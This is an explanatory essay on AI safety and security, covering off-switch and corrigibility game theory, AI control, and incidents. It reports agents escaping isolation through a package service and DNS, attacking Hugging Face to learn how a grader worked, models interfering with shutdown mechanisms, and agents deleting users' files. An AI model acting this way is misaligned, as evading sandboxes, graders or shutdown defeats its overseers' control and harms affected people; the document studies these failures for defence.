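Now suppose that a weak robot is wrongly certain that the action is worth +10. It expects 10 from acting and 10(1 − q) from deferring, because it thinks that the person can only spoil a good plan. It therefore acts if it sees any chance at all of the person making a mistake. The true values haven't changed:

| Person's error rate, q | Robot's estimate for acting | Robot's estimate for deferring | True value of acting | True value of deferring |
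|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

If the person is wrong 10% of the time, the robot bypasses the switch to avoid a loss of 1 that it wrongly predicts, and this causes a loss of 3.

The robot fails here because it is more confident than its knowledge justifies, which would also stop a brilliant robot from deferring. A weak robot that knew how little it knew would defer, but judging its own uncertainty well takes ability. For example, a coding agent that has never considered that a command might delete the home folder won't weigh that outcome when deciding whether to ask.

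Designers could compensate by programming in extra doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the robot's reason to defer but makes it less useful once its doubt exceeds what the evidence warrants. A very uncertain robot can't tell which action to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) rederives the main results with machine learning models that learn what people want from their preferences, so the conflict between certainty and deference isn't limited to hand-picked probabilities.

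### When each side knows something different

It might seem that an AI with less information would at least defer more. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that this is not always so. In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only which version the deletion program was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

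| | Program written for 1.0 | Program written for 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, without being able to say which program it has, the person should agree only on version 2.0, which gives an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older program without asking and asks only about the newer one. The older program does little harm on the wrong computer, and the person can now infer from being asked that the program is the newer, riskier one. The assistant therefore has a reason to act without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

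An AI does not always defer more when it knows less. An assistant that knew nothing about the program could always ask without losing anything, but Garber and colleagues prove that taking away only some of an assistant's information can make it ask less often, and so can giving the person more information. They prove this with specially constructed counterexamples and leave open how often such situations arise in practice.

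One response is to make deference a goal in itself, so that it no longer depends on the AI's uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes five separate goals for the AI, in order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for failing to defer. An AI that pursues these goals perfectly always defers to the person, no matter what either of them knows or how often the person errs.

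Nayebi also calculates what happens when the AI is imperfect. A failure means that the AI acts without waiting, switches itself off, lies or does something irreversible. Its probability is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where the planning error is how far the AI's choices fall short of the best ones, the model error is the largest mistake in its learned version of the goals, and C depends on the weights. Suppose C is 6. If both errors are 0.01, the AI fails at most 30% of the time. If both are 0.04, the limit is 120%, which guarantees nothing. The protection weakens gradually as the AI gets worse, but a weak enough AI has none.

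*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, and at each step the AI either acts or asks. The AI asks because of rewards it has learned rather than built-in doubt about what people want. The designer therefore has to train the AI to recognize when asking is worthwhile, and a poorly trained system may not have learned this.

### Repeated games and costly questions

The off-switch game is a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which an AI learns a person's goals by observing and interacting with that person. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave change the game slightly and find that the robot no longer always obeys. For example, if the game lasts 100 rounds and the person responds to the first plan by telling the robot to switch off, the robot does better by sitting idle for a round and then proposing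 another plan. Letting the person say "wait" as well as "switch off" fixes this, because an order to switch off then implies that no better plan is available.

Asking also takes people's time. In the earlier example with an error rate of 10%, deferring is worth 5 minus the loss from asking, so the robot should ask only if that loss is less than 3. Freedman and Gleave note that a household robot would be practically useless if it asked before picking up every mug.

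They add that the disobedient robots in their examples usually pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the person rejected. This is close to the graceful failure Garrabrant wanted, but it depends on the robot having a roughly correct idea of what people value.

### Robots with the wrong idea of what people want

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a safeguard that relies on a robot following human advice can fail when the robot's code has an error. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which value is correct and advises the robot. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person advises.

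The faulty robot loses 50 in 5% of all games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. No robot can gain more than 2, so the game isn't worth playing. Adding an off-switch that the robot can ignore makes no difference, because the faulty robot estimates the value of switching off at 0 and of continuing at 2 or more.

Carey then considers a robot whose code forces it to shut down on command. The person recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. Working robots earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9. The forced shutdown works even though the robot's reasoning is as wrong as before.

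This protection disappears if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works. Designers could offer the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then even a robot that works correctly would shut down and achieve nothing. They could instead match the reward it would have received by continuing. That works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit. Carey concludes that designers should put the shutdown command in a small, separately verified module that works despite errors elsewhere, and should give the AI no incentive to remove it.

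Disobedience can be useful, though. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two kinds of robot that receive a series of orders from an imperfect person. One always obeys, while the other infers the person's preferences from the orders and does what it thinks the person would want. If the second robot has a correct model of the person, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and better when the person makes mistakes.

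A robot that always obeys can do better than one that acts on a wrong model of what people care about. Suppose a robot that books restaurants assumes people care only about price and distance. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, asks for a table at a restaurant that is more expensive and further away but has no steps. Preferences about price and distance can't explain this order, so the robot treats it as a mistake and books somewhere else. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the one that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

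Milli and colleagues also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often its own method would have followed each order had it been the first. If that rate is well below 100%, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In their simulations, the test helped robots whose models were missing features and did not harm the others.

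But the test uses the robot's own understanding of the orders. Carey describes a robot that can't tell two actions apart, so it records both as the same action and always performs the worse one. It seems to predict the person's orders perfectly, so it passes a test of this kind. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

### Incentives and deterrence

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI the primary goal of shutting itself down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, with an off-switch between them. Designers make the inner sandbox just weak enough that an AI with any dangerous ability could escape it and reach the switch. For example, visiting a particular web page could open the inner sandbox, so an AI that gained free access to the web would immediately shut itself down.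 A weaker AI can't reach the switch, so its best option is to do the work.

The scheme deliberately leaves weak systems running, so it does nothing about accidents that don't require a dangerous ability, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder. A system that doesn't reliably follow its goals could also defeat the scheme. Conitzer points out that a language model with an earlier instruction to complete every objective might put off shutting down until it had finished its work. His informal proof that the scheme prevents dangerous AI depends on assumptions he calls rather strong: developers will first test a less dangerous AI that can reach the switch, that AI will press the switch at once, and the developers will then stop building stronger ones.

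Deterrence has a similar weakness. Suppose an AI would gain 5 from a forbidden action but lose 100 if its operators found out, and there is a 10% chance that they would. The expected loss is 10, so an AI that calculates correctly will refrain. But a threat can't prevent an honest mistake like the Codex deletions. Penalties during training are different, because they can change a model's habits without the model reasoning about punishment.

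### Switches that work without the AI's agreement

This may not matter for a weak system, because its operators can turn it off. A robot that can't get around its off-switch doesn't need a reason to accept it, and Carey's forced shutdown supports this point. Safeguards that work through the AI's own reasoning fail to transfer to weaker systems, but an off-switch doesn't have to work that way.

One way to tell the two kinds of safeguard apart is to imagine replacing the AI with a program that issues random commands. A well-built sandbox would still contain it, cutting the power would still stop it, and people could still restore deleted files from backups it couldn't reach. Deference, self-monitoring and deterrence would do nothing, because they depend on beliefs or goals that the program doesn't have.

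How a developer builds a safeguard can determine whether it depends on the AI's capability. Typing "stop" into a chat window works only if the model understands the message and complies, whereas ending the process through the operating system requires neither. A list of approved commands doesn't rely on the agent's judgment if the operating system enforces it, but it does if the agent decides which commands are similar enough to those on the list.

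An external switch also has limits, since it helps only if somebody notices a problem in time to use it. Interruptions can also change how a learning system behaves later. For example, a robot may learn to avoid the places where people stop it. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that some learning algorithms can avoid this distortion, but *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that their guarantee applies only to particular algorithms and only as learning time approaches infinity. The guarantee gives little assurance about a system that has just started to learn.

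Developers also can't assume that present systems will leave a shutdown switch alone. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. A model can do this without any wish to survive. An agent could also disable its own switch by accident while closing programs it considers unnecessary. In either case, the switch is safer on a machine that the agent can't control.

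## How present AI systems fail, and which safeguards catch it

A model that disables its shutdown mechanism to finish a task is hard to classify. It is doing what its user asked, like an ordinary system, but it has also found a way around a safeguard, like an adversarial one. A company that runs only ordinary systems may be better off with good backups than with costly barriers, so it matters which kind of failure is common. Some people who worry about adversarial AI don't think present models are adversarial. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he was very worried about future ones. The following July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers.

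### Does a flawed objective create an adversary?

An engineer who gets a bridge slightly wrong ends up with a weak bridge. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that getting a powerful AI slightly wrong could be much worse, as if the bridge looked for its own weak points and concealed them until it could bring itself down. The reasoning comes from Christiano:

1. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well.
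2. A model that wanted influence would score well too, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence.
3. The scores therefore can't separate this model from one that wants what its developers want.

Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce such a model. If training did produce one, better tools for understanding networks might not make people much safer. The essay compares this to a prison where the guards start watching one office block. They get better work from the prisoners there, but anyone planning a tunnel will dig it under a different block. An ordinary system's mistakes don't move to avoid inspection. If they are evenly spread across the network, inspecting half of it catches half of them.

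Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher whose comments had prompted the essay, replied that developers can try not to create a powerful adversary, and if they succeed, they never need security against one. For example, people might agree not to build the most dangerous systems, or each generation of AI might help them align a slightly stronger one. Shah thought the job was closer to keeping a failure rate very low than to fighting an opponent. A detector looking for the beginnings of an adversary has no strong adversary working against it yet, but a single miss could produce one that people can't correct. Shah was assuming gradual progress and said he would be much less optimistic if he expected sudden jumps.

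Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, who proposed the non-adversarial principle, also wants never to build an adversary. But Yudkowsky thinks avoiding one is most of the difficulty, and he doesn't want a plan to depend on it being easy. Shah agreed that a plan that didn't depend on this would be better, but thought it would probably take a lot more time and effort, which developers might not have. They disagree about how hard it is to avoid creating an adversary, but neither claims that a system is already an adversary merely because it makes mistakes.

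*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* comes closer to that claim. Developers always rely on assumptions, such as that their training data teaches only good behavior. Because a learning system is built to find out what is true, a strong enough one can discover that an assumption is false and act on it. The developers would then be better off with a weaker learner. The essay treats any such situation as adversarial, even if the AI has no ill will.

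For example, suppose developers reward a programming AI for code in which they can find no security holes. If it happens to write a hole they can't see, they give it full marks, which teaches it to write more holes of that kind. The essay also describes an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations with few adults. Some populations reached low numbers by eating more of their own eggs and larvae. This happened without an adversary, because populations could meet Wade's criterion in many ways and he had not selected for a particular one.

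A commenter objected that a false assumption can cause a disaster even if the machine understands nothing, as in a nuclear reactor. The commenter added that an intelligent system might notice a false assumption and do nothing about it. The essay's author answered that the assumptions that matter are about the learning system itself. That answer doesn't address the second objection, because being able to exploit a false assumption is different from looking for one to exploit.

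The essay suggests a useful test: whether a less capable system would have done less harm. A more capable model would probably not have deleted Codex users' home folders, so the developers needed more capability there, but more capability makes the problem of invisible security holes worse. The essay's argument is about superintelligence and gives little reason to treat an error-prone coding assistant as an adversary.

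Some sceptics think that computer security is the wrong model for machine learning. They point out that changing one bit of a program can crash it, while removing some of a neural network's weights at random usually makes little difference. But this robustness applies only to random damage. Image classifiers also tolerate a lot of random noise, and an attacker can still fool them with a small, deliberately chosen change. The sceptics also complain that security researchers earn credit by demonstrating a break, while alignment researchers have mostly described failures that nobody has seen. That complaint was fairer, but it has been much weaker since July 2026.

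### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

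The figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment.

The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the way the instructions demand, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the required answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and fail them for obtaining the answers improperly. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. An AI-assisted analysis of 100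 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' work, and 21 wanted to help other agents.

These agents were adversarial, since they searched for ways around both their isolation and the grader. But they don't much resemble the schemers described in alignment theory, which hide a long-term goal from their makers. Pursuing a test score was enough to lead these agents to attack. The investigators found that they often reasoned about evading automated security checks and only rarely about evading people.

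The agents' own judgment stopped very little of this. They often recognized that they were acting outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, which it judged to be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). But of the 533 agents active on the shared message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

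Agents were much more likely to join once they had found the others than an average over all runs would show. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only 3.5% of them took part, but the rate among those on the board at the time was more than 25 times as high. The board may not explain all of this difference, because the agents that found it were usually the ones with impossible tasks.

The attack ended for reasons unrelated to the agents' intentions. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Ending a process or revoking a password works equally well whether an agent is attacking or confused.

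About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available version of the model that deleted Codex users' files that same month. The agents at OpenAI had a hacking task, often an impossible one, and other agents to follow. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against hacking. Because a model can be an ordinary system in one job and an adversarial one in another, a developer has to judge whether it is adversarial separately for each job.

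Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model themselves, OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and their agreement did not cover how training had produced the behavior. One incident can't establish how common such behavior is, but according to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems after a mistake in setting up a test gave them Internet access. In a fourth, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. Anthropic blamed its own operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In all four cases the testers had switched off the usual safeguards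 against hacking, so the cases are weak evidence of how often a model would do this during a task such as updating a spreadsheet. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Failures with no goal behind them

The agents that erased files at Codex and a database at PocketOS gained nothing by it, and neither deletion helped with the task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of AI's failure is of this aimless kind. They split a model's error on a question into two parts:

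error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should show mostly bias, while one that fails by accident should show mostly variance.

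The researchers generally asked each model the same question at least 30 times. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Harder questions take longer, which explains part of this. But even among attempts at the same question, longer ones were more incoherent, although about as accurate.

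Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as incoherent, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their ability to identify the right target improved faster than their ability to move towards it consistently. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal.

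Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that is due to variance, so it can rise while the model becomes safer. If the total error falls from 10 to 2 and the share rises from 50% to 90%, the random part falls from 5 to 1.8 and the consistent part from 5 to 0.2. Error-incoherence also measures results rather than aims, so it can be high even when the goal never changes, as with a burglar who tries a different window every night.

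The tasks in these experiments also had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues warn that bias could dominate if developers train a model towards an objective that differs from what they want. The impossible tasks in ExploitGym created a similar conflict, since an agent could pass only by doing what the testers had forbidden. Hägele and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that long tasks produce many aimless errors, but they don't rule out goal-directed errors under such a conflict.

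Repetition is a good safeguard against random errors. Averaging four attempts cuts the variance to a quarter but doesn't change the bias. An agent can't average deletions, but it can write two plans and compare them before it acts. This catches a random slip in one plan but not a misunderstanding behind both, and reviewers with the same training have the same limitation. An adversarial agent could also write the same harmful plan twice. A backup helps in all of these cases if the agent can't reach it, but at PocketOS the agent could.

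### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Several agents working together can fail in a way that one agent wouldn't, even if none of them is trying to get around anything. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight coders. The agents in each team were copies of the same Claude model and worked towards the same goals.

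In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, sending one home costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. The test had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if all 27 had sepsis and it treated no one else, the average cost would be $1,445.

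Teams of agents wrote programs that missed more patients than those written by single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second job, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on a different job.

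Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Each coder was assigned one part of the program. Teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, to notice that it endangered patients, and to fix it when they did notice. The researchers estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the plain team disappeared after accounting for these three behaviors. The table shows averages across the five models.

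| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the plain team | Advantage left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

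The safety lead was a coder whom the manager made responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it. The document stated the safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing up the work. It barely changed how often anyone tested the program, but it seems to have made each coder more cautious. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy, although it closed only part of the gap for one model in the news job.

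Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. In the sepsis job, telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole program didn't fix the problem either. These results fit Sagan's account of guards who each assume somebody else is watching.

The evidence has some weaknesses. An AI model classified the agents' behavior, and it had access to each program's performance results. All the models came from Anthropic. In the news job, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The teams that missed more patients also saved more money, so part of the difference may be a choice between conflicting goals rather than carelessness.

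Even so, the remedy would worry a designer who feared that the agents were scheming, because a scheming safety lead could change any file in the project. That designer would want to keep the agents apart and give each as little authority as possible. The plain team was fairly close to this, since its coders could not message one another. Better isolation would have helped at OpenAI, where the agents cooperated too well, but in the sepsis job the coders kept to their own parts and nobody looked after the patients.

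### Working with a model that might be scheming

*AI control* refers to safety measures designed to hold even if the model is trying to subvert them. Developers who use it assume they can't rule out that their model is scheming, and they ask how much harm it could do if it were. They also assume the model can't yet defeat every check people could devise, so control is a plan for the years before superintelligence.

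Control makes a model less useful. If people check every line of code that an AI writes, the work may go little faster than if they wrote it themselves, while checking nothing keeps the full speed but gives no protection. Researchers look for arrangements in between that lose as little useful work as possible for a given level of safety. If the model never schemes, the lost work is like the performance that controllers and image classifiers lose when they are made robust.

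Critics object that control may target the wrong failure. Suppose a company asks an AI how to align its much more capable successor. A scheming model might sabotage the answer, but an honest one could cause the same disaster by writing a confident, well-organized plan with a mistake that nobody notices. Measures against sabotage would find none in that plan. The same-harm condition fails here because a bound on the harm from deliberate subversion doesn't cover the harm from bad advice.

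Defenders of control can reply that it was never meant to solve this problem, and that an honest model's poor work is easier to handle by ordinary means. People can test an honest model on problems they have already solved and expect it to try just as hard on new ones. A schemer might do well on the tests and badly wherever nobody can check. Some checks for sabotage will also catch honest mistakes. This is a fair defense of control as one safeguard among several, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, because alignment research has few solved problems that resemble the unsolved ones.

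Wijk and colleagues ran into this difficulty themselves when they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyze the Hugging Face attack, because there was far more material than they could read. The model produced well over a thousand pages. It made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They noticed no lies but couldn't rule them out, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

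People may also be losing the ability to tell a mistake from a deception by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal signals.

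### Training a model to be less adversarial

If a model can behave normally in some situations and adversarially in others, training might reduce the number of situations in which it behaves adversarially. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests.

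The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas. This only reduced the rate to 15%. They then used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons for behaving well, and the rate fell to about 3%. With almost three times as much of this data, the rate fell to about 1%.

A very different kind of training, on examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked just as well with a small fraction of the data. The resulting model also did better than the others on a broader assessment of misbehavior. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles for it, the rate went back up to 19%.

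Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved because its safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, with hardly any tasks that involved using tools. In an unfamiliar situation, it may have relied on what it had learned about AI from its pretraining text, including science fiction. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate test, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

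Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the influence of early training data more directly by training language models from scratch. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. Essays about scheming superintelligence might therefore contribute slightly to the behavior they warn about. But the models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers had increased the share of such documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much the existing essays matter.

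Good results on one test can be misleading. Training on dilemmas similar to the test lowered the misbehavior rate there but didn't reduce misbehavior in separate audits, so it mainly made the problem harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude found training fixes for all ten kinds of failure it worked on, but this result also calls for caution because the reported success was on the benchmarks the fixes were meant to improve.

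Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its scoring if training rewards that. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to exploit a scoring system. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the fictional dilemmas, but Claude Mythos 5, a later model, took unauthorized actions on the real Internet.

Training of this kind changes how often a model misbehaves, but even a low rate doesn't rule out misbehavior in the worst case. At a rate of 1%, a company that put 1,000 agents into such dilemmas should expect about ten to misbehave. If the agents can communicate, even one may be too many, since one agent set up the main message board that about 1,200 agents came to use.

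## Which safeguards serve both cases, and how to choose

A company rarely knows in advance whether an agent's next failure will be a mistake or an attempt to get around safeguards. It doesn't have to guess if it chooses safeguards that limit what can happen to its files and machines, because those limits hold whatever the agent's reasons are. Encryption, least privilege, sandboxing, backups and staged release were all developed for ordinary computing, and all can work this way.

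### Safeguards that do two jobs

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. People mostly use it to stop thieves from reading their data, but it protects the data on a laptop left on a train just as well. Verizon's 2014 report on security incidents counted about 15 losses for every theft, so protection after accidental losses may account for much of encryption's benefit.

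Modern encryption usually also adds a tag, a short code calculated from the message and a secret key, which lets the recipient detect any change. The tag is designed to stop an adversary, but it also catches accidental changes better than older protection designed for accidents. Most Internet traffic carries a 16-bit checksum to catch random errors. Jonathan Stone and Craig Partridge studied real traffic in 2000 and estimated that between one packet in 16 million and one in 10 billion contains an error the checksum misses. A 128-bit tag would miss a random change about once in 3 × 10³⁸. An attacker can defeat the checksum every time by changing the packet and recalculating it, but without the key can do little better than guess the tag.

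Encryption doesn't protect data from someone who has the key, though, and an agent that works on customers' records needs to read them. Encryption also doesn't prevent the agent from deleting files.

*Least privilege* means giving a program only the access it needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Although their paper was about security, they recommended the principle mainly because it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". An agent that can write to only three of a company's 100 databases can damage at most those three, whether it is confused or hostile.

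OpenAI describes a model that searched other machines for a missing resource without a good reason. It got into some that belonged to the same user but failed to get into other employees' machines. A new monitoring system missed the incident when OpenAI replayed it as a test. Access limits can therefore contain an overreach that goes undetected.

Companies often apply the principle of least privilege badly. Microsoft reported in 2023 that accounts on the main cloud platforms used only about 1% of the permissions they held. Even when the principle is applied well, some dangerous access remains because some jobs need it. An agent that tidies a database, for example, has to be able to delete records. Access that is too narrow can also cause harm, so many hospitals let doctors override the limits on patients' records in an emergency, and the hospital reviews the override afterwards.

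Sandboxing has been used against both bugs and attacks. In 1993 Robert Wahbe and colleagues showed how to stop a faulty part of a program from corrupting the rest by adding checks to its instructions. Google later used a related method to run untrusted code from websites. In Wahbe's tests on one machine, preventing the faulty part from writing or jumping outside its own area of memory slowed it by about 4%. Also blocking reads outside that area raised the slowdown to about 22%. Most of the slowdown therefore came from blocking reads, which matters mainly against spies, since bugs do most of their damage by writing.

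A sandbox usually fails at an opening that ordinary work requires. OpenAI's agents needed software packages, so their isolated machines could reach an internal package service called Artifactory. In July 2026 the agents wrote files there to exchange messages and reached the Internet through the same service, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In September another OpenAI agent, training on a search task, sent a question to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Closing such openings protects against both kinds of failure but removes access that somebody needed.

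Backups undo damage without anyone needing to decide who was to blame, but they need testing. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted the main database by mistake. The company found that none of its five backup and replication methods was working reliably. It recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made six hours earlier.

A backup that the agent's account cannot alter protects against both attackers and ordinary agents. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 94% of organizations hit by ransomware said the attackers had tried to destroy or lock their backups, and 57% of these attempts had succeeded. Ordinary agents also destroy backups, though less often, as PocketOS found.

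Copies that update one another can also fail together. When the NotPetya malware hit the shipping company Maersk in 2017, it wiped nearly all of the roughly 150 servers that held the map of the company's network and were supposed to back one another up. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it. Even a good backup can't recall a leaked document, reverse a payment, or repair slow corruption that began before the oldest copy.

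Staged release, which would have limited the CrowdStrike outage, can also stop an attack. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test system took half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a back door that someone had hidden in XZ Utils, a compression program on most Linux systems. The altered versions had reached trial releases of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable releases that most servers run.

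For an ordinary fault, it is easy to calculate how many uses each stage needs. If an agent does something destructive in one session out of 1,000, a trial of 3,000 sessions has a 95% chance of revealing the problem, since 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. But an agent that waits to misbehave until it has wide access would behave well in all 3,000. Staged release works against an adversary only if the adversary can't recognize the early stages, or if its preparations leave a trace, as the back door did.

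### Four ways that safety and security can interact

Engineers who build power stations and pipelines have studied this problem systematically. They use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against attacks, and until fairly recently separate teams usually handled the two. In 2015, Siwar Kriaa, Ludovic Piètre-Cambacédès and colleagues surveyed methods for combining them. They sort pairs of requirements, one for safety and one for security, into four types of relationship. The examples in this table apply the scheme to a coding agent.

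| Relationship | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | Meeting one requirement helps to meet the other | Backups that the agent can't reach repair both mistakes and sabotage |
| Conflicting | Meeting one makes the other harder to meet | Security requires the agent to stop when its reviewer crashes, while safety requires it to finish a half-done update |
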